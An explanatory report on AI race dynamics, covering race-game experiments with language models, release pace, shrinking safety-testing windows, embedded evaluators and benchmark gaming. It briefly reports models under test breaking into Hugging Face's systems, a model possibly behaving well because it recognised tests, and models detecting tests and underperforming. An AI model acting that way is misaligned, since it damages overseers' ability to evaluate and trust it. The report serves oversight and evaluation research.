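In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and added versions for three to five players. The team included both researchers behind the human experiment. Each model played against copies of itself, and a program kept score and described the state of the race before each decision.

A model can reply "unsafe" in the right format without following the game, so the team first tested whether a model understood the rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always looked up a single round's payoff correctly. It did much worse at keeping track of the race, working out the current state in 37% of attempts, updating it after another move in 22%, and calculating an expected payoff in 17%.

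How the game was presented also affected Qwen's choices. In one test, the team replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the same game through different stories. Changing the story shifted the rate of unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe but made no difference when Q did, although a player who understood the game would have had no reason to care which letter meant safe.

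Qwen was not among the seven models the team compared with people, and the paper reports no equivalent check for those seven. Newer models can presumably add up steps more reliably, but their choices might still change if the wording did.

The table gives the percentage of choices that were unsafe at each maximum risk, for people and for the five models with a published breakdown. The human figures leave out the first round, and each model figure comes from only ten races.

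| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds. Opus 5's rate varied sharply with the maximum, from almost every time under the 10% maximum to almost never under the 90% maximum. Based on the earnings table, this is close to the best strategy for a player facing a copy of itself.

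People varied much more than any one model did. When Pham and colleagues grouped players with similar opening rounds, people appeared in all eleven groups, while every Opus 5 player fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option about as often as people did, but its choices were much less tied to the rival's last move. In a statistical model that predicted each choice, that move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

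A cautious person often meets a reckless rival, but a cautious model playing against copies of itself never does. This probably explains some of the difference in variety between people's games and models' games.

The team also varied the prompt's description of the company's executive, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from one extreme to the other raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Anyone simulating an AI race with language models could therefore get almost any level of recklessness by rewriting a sentence of the prompt.

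The larger races don't settle whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, as most of the formal models predict. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. This part of the study tested only these two models, and the payoffs changed with the number of players. If everyone plays safe, each player earns 0.33 points a round in a three-player race but loses 0.2 in a five-player one. An increase in unsafe play could therefore come from the payoffs instead of the extra rivals.

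### What the games can show about companies

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, so the experiment can't measure the effect of competition. That would take a control group playing alone for the same prize. A lone player who was sure of the prize would have little reason to take risks under the 60% maximum. One unsafe choice in nine rounds would gain at most 1.4 points and lose about 7 on average through the risk of a setback. But some people would surely choose unsafe anyway, out of curiosity or because they misjudged the odds. Without knowing how many, no one can say how much of the 56% is due to rivalry.

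Other experiments have included such a control group, but they tested honesty and generosity instead of technological risk. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment. They then randomly assigned 18,123 people to a competitive or a non-competitive version of one of these experiments. Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time.

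The results also varied widely between designs. Huber and colleagues calculate that a new experiment of this kind could plausibly find anything from a moderate harm (0.48 standard deviations) to a smaller benefit (0.31), so one race game, however well run, is weak evidence about competition in general.

Stronger competition can also affect leaders and laggards differently. In a laboratory experiment on research spending, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, found that stronger competition led players level with their rivals to invest more, while those behind invested less, especially when time was short. Investment costs money at once, whereas an unsafe choice in the AI race game brings in more, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the idea that laggards take more risks. Falling behind may motivate people when catching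 up is cheap and discourage them when it is expensive.

In the AI race game, an unsafe winner could lose its own earnings but could not hurt its rival or anyone else. Companies that bear only part of the damage, as in several of the formal models, might take more risks than these players did. Their staff might instead take fewer risks because they care about the people they could harm. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

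Players could also see exactly how safe their rival's last move had been, so they couldn't misjudge it. A real company can see when a rival launches a model, but it often can't see how thoroughly the rival tested it. It might mistake a fast launch for a careless one and cut its own testing in response, or fail to notice that a rival has skimped on testing.

The players were individuals competing for £2 in a session of about 20 minutes. A company has a board, lawyers and customers who may leave after a failure, which could make it more careful. It also has investors and far more money at stake, which could make it less careful. Finding out what real developers do when they fall behind requires documented cases.

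Role-playing exercises come closer to this setting but lack experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams represent governments and AI companies. The teams negotiate with one another and can keep their research secret. In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. When all research was public, the company teams almost always ended up racing. They often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally.

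However, these findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also decided how players' moves turned out and had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They had helped design the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the frequency of races is unsurprising. The players' deception is more informative, because the rules allowed secrecy without requiring anyone to lie. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that deception was common and trust was hard to secure even when teams had agreed to slow down and focus on safety.

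## How fast models are released and how long they are tested

Unlike the race games, launch records can show how quickly real developers release models. Companies announce their launches, so the dates are easy to collect. Testing times are much harder to find, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from testers and journalists.

### Time at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By mid-2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

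The leading model often changed while the leading company stayed the same. In Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, 17 models set a record after GPT-4, but only nine of them took the lead from another company. Between the launches of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held first place on 668 of 831 days, or 80% of the time. The median time in first place was seven weeks for a model and about eleven weeks for a company.

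Competition may still have sped up some of these launches. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. Google led again in November with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it after 23 days. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro can't have caused OpenAI to build it. The launch could have affected when OpenAI released o3, but the dates alone can't rule out coincidence.

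Some of the lead changes are also too small to be certain. In the September data, Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, each with a margin of error of roughly three points. An earlier version of the index put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, so whether Anthropic took the lead in June depends on the version used.

Developers can also keep releasing models without advancing the frontier. Between Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026 and 13 August, they released at least 20 models on Epoch's list, none of which scored higher than Fable 5. Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the previous few weeks to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake.

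The lull ended on 3 September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. By November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The lead has therefore changed at least twice more since the summer.

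### What counts as a release

The pace of OpenAI's releases in 2026 depends on whether you count models or numbered versions. Epoch lists 11 OpenAI models from 1 January to 13 August, or one every 20 days. They belong to four numbered versions, GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, or one every 56 days. OpenAI released three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July alone. A count of models also includes some that are well below the frontier, such as GPT-5.5 Instant, which was released in May and scored below several models from the previous summer.

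Release rates can also be measured by counting only flagships, the models a company presents as its main products. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, counts 14 flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic between 1 January and 22 September, or one every 19 days, although its title gives an average of six days. A chart in the article, reproduced from social media, puts the interval at 73 days in 2023 and 18 in 2026.

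Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more flagships over the same period, bringing the combined rate to about one every six days. None of these models led Epoch's index, where every top model since GPT-4 has been a hosted one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A count of index leaders is therefore useful for tracking how fast the frontier is moving, but someone worried about open-weight models, many of them Chinese, would want a count that includes these other releases.

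A launch can happen without new capabilities. In the last nine days of September 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, describes the month's launches as mostly mid-tier and cheaper models. Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5 and came with safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model. Cheaper models can make both misuse and benefits more widespread, but testers probably have fewer new abilities to look for in them.

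Developers also withdraw models sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, for 14 October, less than six months later. Customers have to keep adjusting to such changes. According to 新智元, software that switched off Opus 5's step-by-step reasoning could fail on Opus 5.5, released two months later, because the new model no longer accepts that setting. Anthropic advised customers to repeat their tests instead of carrying their settings over.

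### Whether rules slow releases

If regulation slows launches, models should reach strictly regulated markets later. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looks for such delays among 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares each model's launch in the EU and UK with its US launch. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%.

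The researchers used public sources to judge the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text models.

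The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never waited for the model at the top of Epoch's index. The EU waited once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although developers there could use the model through the API immediately. By Epoch's current scores, Claude 3 Opus led for 40 days, so an OpenAI model had already overtaken it by the time EU chat users got it.

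Delays became less common, perhaps because companies got better at complying or because regulators clarified the rules. GovAI found no delays to publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. However, developers released several models only to selected organisations, and Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos because of American export controls.

So rules can slow a launch, but these were mainly privacy rules, which don't require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any launches. This is a weak test of the Act, because its duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the dataset ends. The method would also miss a delay if a company postponed a launch worldwide to satisfy European regulators, because the American date would move too. For the same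 reason, the comparison can't measure the effect of American rules such as California's.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* (2025), which summarises that report, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with newer models, sometimes less than a week. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, and pointed to automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

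The newspaper's eight sources were a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). That is a decent number for a claim about one company's practice, but it doesn't show whether the two groups lost the same amount of time. Comparing later models with GPT-4 may also overstate how much testing time has fallen, because GPT-4 was a single large step by a company with no close rival, while many of OpenAI's later releases updated models that testers already knew.

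In July 2026, some testers were still complaining that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios did not name the models or give dates, so it is unclear from the article how common such short testing periods are.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that companies often give outside evaluators much less time. The table lists these figures alongside launch dates from Epoch.

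| Model | Launch date | Reported time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Six months |
| Newer OpenAI models, as of April 2025 | Models not named | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | One week for outside evaluators |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | One week or less for outside evaluators |
| Various models, as of July 2026 | Models not named | Days instead of weeks, in some cases |
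| EU Code of Practice | Applies to most evaluations | At least 20 business days |

The table would be more useful if it gave the date outside access began for each recent frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

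System cards only partly make up for limited testing. Developers can now break California law by publishing them late, but a card published on time can still describe only a week of testing. Users who read it on launch day can't do anything about tests the developer skipped.

### What testers can do in three weeks

With three weeks or less to test a model, evaluators mostly use tools they already have. They can run public benchmarks, try standard ways of getting round the model's safeguards, and form a rough idea of what it can do. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, or build the software a model needs to attempt a long task. They often can't repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. So they tend to find obvious faults and may miss dangerous abilities that take more skill to draw out.

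Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Checking this takes extra experiments, and Apollo had less than a week for its testing.

A longer testing period doesn't help much if testers can't use the extra time. Evaluators told Axios that they often share one connection to the model and soon reach its cap on requests. A month of access under such a cap could yield fewer results than a week of unrestricted use.

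Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for this information.

Longer testing windows can delay a release, and the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators. The model may also change so much during four weeks of testing that the results no longer describe the version the public gets. A developer could avoid this by freezing the model, but it would then have to hold back improvements, possibly including safety fixes, until the testers finished.

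### Evaluators inside the companies

Some harms can happen before a model is released, so even a long pre-release test may not prevent them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests.

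This is a large part of the case for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

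Both companies then made larger commitments. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

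These arrangements could make the length of the testing period before release less important. An evaluator who already knows a company's systems doesn't have to learn them from scratch when a new model arrives, and can watch staff use the model long before launch. An evaluator based permanently at the company may also find out whether it skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework, which an outsider sending requests to a finished model can't see.

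However, the evaluators have no power to stop a launch, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with a public report at least every three months. At the recent pace, the lead on Epoch's index would change about twice between reports. The public would often read about a model's problems after its replacement had launched, although the evaluators could raise them inside the company sooner.

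### Why testing time may have shrunk

Testing periods shortened as competition grew. GPT-4 was tested for six months and then led for a year, while the models that followed were tested for days or weeks and led for weeks. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a developer with a smaller lead must take fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the cuts to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge, and TechBriefly mentions pressure from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's. But the trend comes from only a few companies and could have several causes.

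The explanation closest to OpenAI's own is that automated tests can be just as thorough in less time. This is plausible for routine checks, and AI has sped up other parts of the work. 新智元 reports that Anthropic estimated Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But automation doesn't address the testers' main complaint, that they have no time to invent new tests. It may also help less than it used to, because many models now score so highly on the standard cybersecurity benchmarks that running those benchmarks faster reveals little.

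Smaller steps between versions could also justify shorter tests. Since late 2024, each record on Epoch's index has beaten the previous one by about two points on average. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a minor update may need only basic outside access. However, frequent small steps add up quickly. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one could miss a large change over six months.

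Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether frequent launches merely make progress look faster. It repeats its analysis using only the main numbered releases, and again using daily scores smoothed between launches. Its main conclusion, that progress on several measures sped up with reasoning models, held both times. So the steps between versions are smaller mainly because developers release more often, and a tester who skips every second version would face a bigger jump than before.

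The number of launches may itself limit testing, because few organisations can test these models. An evaluator that spent the Code's 20 business days on each of the 42 flagships counted by 新智元 would have been testing four or five at a time. Even if every developer offered four weeks of access, evaluators would need more staff and money to use it. Rivalry may contribute, since it can lead companies to launch more often, but a company without rivals would strain its testers in the same way if it released as many models.

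Competition also affects what evaluators are willing to ask for. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence. A rule that guaranteed every evaluator 20 business days for testing would reduce the dependence without putting any one developer at a disadvantage.

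## How capability is measured and compared

Whether a new model counts as a large or small advance depends on the method used to measure it. Developers and outside testers mostly rely on individual benchmark scores, indexes that combine many benchmarks, user votes, and comparisons with the time people need for the same work. The leading models now perform so similarly that the choice of method often determines which one ranks first.

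### Scores on a single benchmark

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Those tasks are only a sample of the ones someone could have written, so the score has a sampling error. For a score p on n independent tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that gets 70% of 500 questions right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the model could plausibly score from 66% to 74% on another 500 questions of the same difficulty. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

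Many hard benchmarks are much smaller than this because experts have to write and check each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, uses a set of 70 scientific research tasks called Terminal-Bench-Science. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%. Each score has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the four-point gap between them equals about three tasks. The company runs every task three times, which reduces the effect of luck between attempts but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

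Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose that on a 500-question benchmark one model alone solves 60 questions, the other alone solves 40, and they agree on the rest. The first leads by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give a margin of nearly 6. The more precise calculation requires each model's result on every question, which a headline score doesn't include.

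### Votes between two answers

On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of votes for A, leaving out ties, is

1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 70-point lead has a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.175)), or about 60%, so the lower-rated model wins about four votes in ten. A 200-point lead gives a win rate of 76%.

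Confirming a small rating gap takes many votes. If two models are compared 1,000 times and one wins 600 of the votes, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 49 to 93 points. Arena can narrow that interval by also using each model's results against other opponents.

Votes capture things that are hard to score automatically, such as whether an explanation is clear. But a voter often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and may prefer one that is longer, friendlier or more confident. A high rating is therefore good evidence that people like a model's answers and weaker evidence that the model can do difficult work.

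### Indexes that combine many benchmarks

Epoch's index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would reward a model for skipping the hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the solution, which Epoch borrowed from educational testing. A statistical model estimates each language model's ability C, each benchmark's difficulty D and each benchmark's slope α together. The expected score is

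1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The formula can also compare models when some results are missing. In an example with two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1, model X scores 80% on the first and 30% on the second, while model Y has taken only the second and scores 60%. The formula puts Y 12.5 points above X and predicts that Y would score about 93% on the first benchmark. This works if both benchmarks draw on the same general ability. If Y's developer trained it specifically for the second benchmark, the estimate is too high.

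A benchmark's slope determines how large an improvement looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A developer could therefore present the same model as a modest update or a breakthrough, depending on which result it reports.

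Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range that should contain its true score with 90% probability. New results can shift the scores of older models. The units have no meaning of their own, but when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

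Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach. It runs nine benchmarks itself and calculates a weighted average of the scores. The table shows the version it introduced in October 2026, with the leading model on each benchmark at that time.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Leader in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (rating of 1812) |
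| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office work across several apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing computer commands | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
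| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research tasks | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts without guessing | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (score of 48) |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many fields | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

Six models from five companies each led at least one benchmark, so the overall winner depends on each benchmark's weight. Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 4 points on FrontierCode and lost to it by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each of these benchmarks counts for 15% of the index, so the differences cancel out. They would still matter to a software company or a chemistry laboratory choosing between the two models.

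Changing the benchmarks in an index can also change how models rank. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September. Under the October version of the index, Argon scored 50 and Astra scored 57. Scores from different versions can't establish a trend, so these don't show that Argon got worse or Astra got better. Epoch's index is better for comparisons over several years, although it uses some scores that developers reported themselves.

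### Task length

METR measures capability in human working time. It has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Each model then tries the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here β is the steepness of the curve and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because the formula uses logarithms, an increase from one hour to two counts as much as one from four hours to eight.

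Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With a steepness of 0.6, chosen here for illustration, a model with that horizon would succeed on 77% of three-hour tasks, 65% of six-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks that take a person about 2.4 hours or less. The horizon measures difficulty by the time a person would need, so the model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

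This unit is easier to understand than a point on an index, but METR can locate the halfway point only if it has tasks that the model fails. As models improve, METR has to find longer tasks and pay people to complete them. The estimates are therefore least certain for the strongest models, which people most want to know about.

Whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the measure. The acceleration that Epoch AI links to reasoning models shows up on its own index, on METR's time horizon and on a set of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers' recent training has not focused on that setting. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models directly against those checks.

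### Who leads depends on the test

In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which ranked third. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also gives results from a separate index of coding agents, which are models that use tools to write and edit software.

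| Model | General index | Coding agent index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First | 58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second, about 62 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Third, 61 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 58 |

Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at less than half the cost per task ($6.86 against $15.47). A newer model isn't necessarily better at a particular task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general index but no higher as a coding agent, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower at coding than the version before it.

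GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranks the top two models in a different order from the Artificial Analysis index. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects frontier models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, law and cybersecurity. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they call it bad at software engineering. The difference is probably due in part to coding, which makes up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index but is only one of GDPx's 11 fields.

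Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the general index on 28 October with a score of 59, one point ahead of Opus 5.5, when only selected users had access to it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) notes that the model was behind in coding and office work even then.

### What goes wrong when developers compete on scores

A good score at launch attracts customers, so developers have a reason to raise scores in ways that don't make the model more useful. The simplest way is to train on the test. This can also happen by accident, because benchmark questions circulate online and end up in training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 68% (all of the memorised fifth plus 60% of the rest). Adding more questions doesn't remove this error if the same share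 of them has leaked.

Testers respond by keeping questions or answers private. Such material now makes up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. This defence is incomplete, because testing a hosted model means sending the questions to its developer's computers and trusting the developer not to keep them.

Developers can also test many versions and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some developers test variants privately and choose which scores to make public. Meta tried 27 private variants before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. If 27 equally good variants had ratings with a standard error of 10 points each, the top-rated one would, on average, appear about 20 points better than it is. That is worth only about 3 extra votes in 100, but it can change the order when the leaders are close. Arena can remove this error by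 collecting new votes after launch and leaving out the old ones.

Developers can also use private trials to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. When Meta launched Llama 4, it cited an Arena rating for an experimental chat version that people could not download.

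Unequal elicitation is harder to spot, because every published number may be correct. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That difference is much larger than the gaps between leading models, so a developer can make its model look strong by comparing its own highest setting with a rival's default. More effort doesn't always raise the score. Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at its second-highest setting and 28.0% at its highest, though with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

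Testers who want to compare models fairly have to decide what equal treatment means. For its general index, Artificial Analysis tries to test all models under identical conditions. In its coding agent comparison, Neon ran in Google's own coding tool and Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's, which is closer to what customers get but mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the tool. Failing to draw out a model's full ability is a more serious problem in safety testing, because it can hide dangerous capabilities. A low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the model detected the test and performed below its ability.

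Old benchmarks stop distinguishing good models from better ones. By Epoch's formula, a model rated 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI and a model rated 165 about 98%. Sampling error could easily hide that difference, although a 5-point gain on Epoch's scale once corresponded to a doubling of task length. A developer relying on this benchmark could conclude that an important upgrade had changed almost nothing.

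Removing easy questions solves this problem but can widen the gap between models' scores. For its physics test, Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 questions because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, scored 45%. If both models can solve all 30 dropped questions, the 27-point gap would shrink to about 15 points on the full set.

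Developers also choose which results to announce, so a company can truthfully advertise whichever ones make its model look best. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Those scores put Kimi K3 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis ranked it behind both rivals. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, reports that Kimi K3 came second on one index, third on another and first on a leaderboard for website code.

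Outsiders often have no second result to check a reported score against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Of all results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings used. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, developers never supplied all these details, and outsiders did so 16.6% of the time.

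Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select flattering results. To limit this bias, it runs its own tests and adds scores from independent leaderboards. Competition encourages developers to exaggerate, but it also gives customers a reason to want comparisons from organizations that don't sell models.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Analysts convert score gaps into time to estimate how long a government or a security team has before anyone can download a given capability. They take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first reached it. Estimates from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months.

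| Measure | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis index, Amazon's Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

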